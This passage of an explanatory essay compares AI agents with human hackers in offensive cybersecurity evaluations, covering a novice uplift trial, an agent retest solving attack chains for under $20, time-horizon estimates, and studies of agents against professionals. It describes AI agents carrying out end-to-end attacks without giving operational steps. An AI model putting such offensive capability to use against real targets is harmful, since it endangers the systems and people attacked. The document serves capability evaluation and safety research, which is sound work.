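Testing people also helps explain an agent's failures. Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave A1 up to two hours on each at five levels of hints. It found all four at least once. So its main difficulty seems to have been recognising a promising weakness, since it could often do the rest. Lin and colleagues could have run the same test from a drawn graph, but only for weaknesses its author knew about.

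### Novices with and without AI

Professionals are the natural comparison if the question is whether an agent could replace one. RAND, commissioned by AISI, studied whether AI makes less skilled attackers more dangerous. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 novices and technical users, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half, the control group, worked without AI. The baseline was the control group's measured performance on three end-to-end attack chains, each a sequence of challenges.

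On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical users. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical users were 1.4 times as fast. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, which slowed them down.

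Aguirre and colleagues published these results in May 2026 and concluded that there was limited evidence of AI helping people complete a whole attack. But a month later, the same organisation gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

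They concluded that attacks beyond the reach of non-experts in 2025 were now open to anyone who could install Claude Code. That is probably right, but no novices used the agent in the retest. The simple prompts were typed by researchers who had already run a study on these challenges. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target. Because the retest changed both the models and the way they were used, from a chatbot to an agent, it can't separate the two effects.

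The trial's control group remains useful because it shows how hard these challenges are for novices working without AI, which made the later result striking. If Sperisen and colleagues had only had a written solution to each challenge, a solve in under an hour would have been much harder to interpret.

### Turning expert times into a time horizon

Time is the most common measure for comparing agents with people who never take the same test. The research non-profit METR introduced the method for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

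In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied the method to hacking. It starts from a formula that exam designers use:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ controls how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. Human time stands in for difficulty. If $\beta$ is the logarithm of the human time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the formula becomes

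$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person exactly $h$. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $a$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is 60 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Everything depends on $t$, and people often haven't been timed.

| Study | Source of the human times | Example result |
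|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Competition records for 40 tasks, estimates for nearly all of the other 512 | Best models: 6 minutes at 50% |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals, for 291 tasks | Opus 4.6: 3.2 hours at 50% |
| AISI, 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16 minutes at 80% |

Peters, a software engineer, relied heavily on an AI model to estimate the longer tasks. The 40 competition times came from Cybench and record how long the first team took to solve each challenge. A reader pointed out that these are the fastest times, not a typical expert's. Peters agreed and added that they had also anchored the other estimates. If a typical expert would take three times as long, the six-minute horizon would be closer to 18 minutes. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes Peters's later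 plan for a larger version with paid professional estimates.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, did bring in professionals. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus found horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The token budget mattered a great deal here too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million. At the study's doubling rate, a rise of that size would take about ten months.

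AISI has the best human data of the three, but it has the least for the longest tasks, where the data matters most. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few timed experts for those. In May 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limited token budget. The human times can't help much after that, because the tasks no longer show where the model would start to fail.

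If experts' time estimates are all half the true value, every horizon comes out half as long as it should, but the doubling time stays the same. If experts underestimate long tasks more than short ones, the doubling time is wrong too. This second kind of error could distort figures such as AISI's, which estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November and 4.7 months the following February. METR (2026) raises the same worry about its own software tasks, since most of the longer ones have no timed baseline.

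Even measured times leave out some failures. METR excludes unsuccessful attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If it counted a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours, its task lengths would go up. Its horizon estimates are also uncertain. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

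### If an agent matches the route, is it as good as the expert?

Suppose an expert who has never seen the invented company spends six hours on the staff workstation and other dead ends, then completes Route A in three. The write-up covers only those last three hours. An agent that follows the same route matches the write-up, but it may have found the route by luck or by trying everything. Much of the expert's skill went into deciding which targets to abandon and when, during the six hours that the write-up leaves out.

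Lin and colleagues' study of professionals shows how much a route can leave out. People and ARTEMIS followed broadly the same cycle of scanning, choosing a target, probing it and exploiting it. But the best people tended to dig deeper after a success, while ARTEMIS usually submitted its finding and moved on. Eight of the ten people found a way to control Windows machines through a remote-access device. ARTEMIS examined the same type of device and reported minor faults in its settings, but missed the serious one. ARTEMIS sometimes did better. Participant 2 made a note to return to a promising directory server and never did, whereas ARTEMIS sent a helper to investigate at once.

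An agent can also equal skilled people without working like them. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two reverse-engineering challenges, which meant working out what a program does without its source code. An earlier study had given people the same programs, so the researchers could compare the answers and the paths through the code. They scored understanding out of seven and tested whether they could rule out a model being more than one point worse than the best human group. They could do so on both challenges for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

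People followed the program's local structure and kept returning to parts they had read, while the strong models jumped around, collected large amounts of code and rarely went back. When Doria and colleagues gave the models more readable code, the models fetched less of it and understood just as much. Scoring the models on how closely they matched the human path would have penalised them for a difference that did not hurt their results. However, the researchers tested only two small programs, and they expect the models' approach to become a problem on large ones.

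People and agents also find different things hard. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran agents on 17 new challenges from a live 24-hour university contest. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, but some challenges that stopped people were easy for agents, and vice versa. An agent that keeps up with an expert on one route may therefore fall well behind on another. The agent's rank also depends on who competed. Of the 95 competitors, 41 had access to an AI assistant supplied by the researchers, and most of those 41 were undergraduates.

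A reader needs to know who the humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Lin and colleagues report all three, and the details show the limits of the comparison. Their participants were working professionals who volunteered for about ten hours, whereas a government hacking team can spend months on one target, with specialists for each stage. The study rates how hard a weakness is to exploit on a ten-point scale, where 10 means the attack needs a nation state's resources. No valid finding listed for a person or an agent rated above 8.
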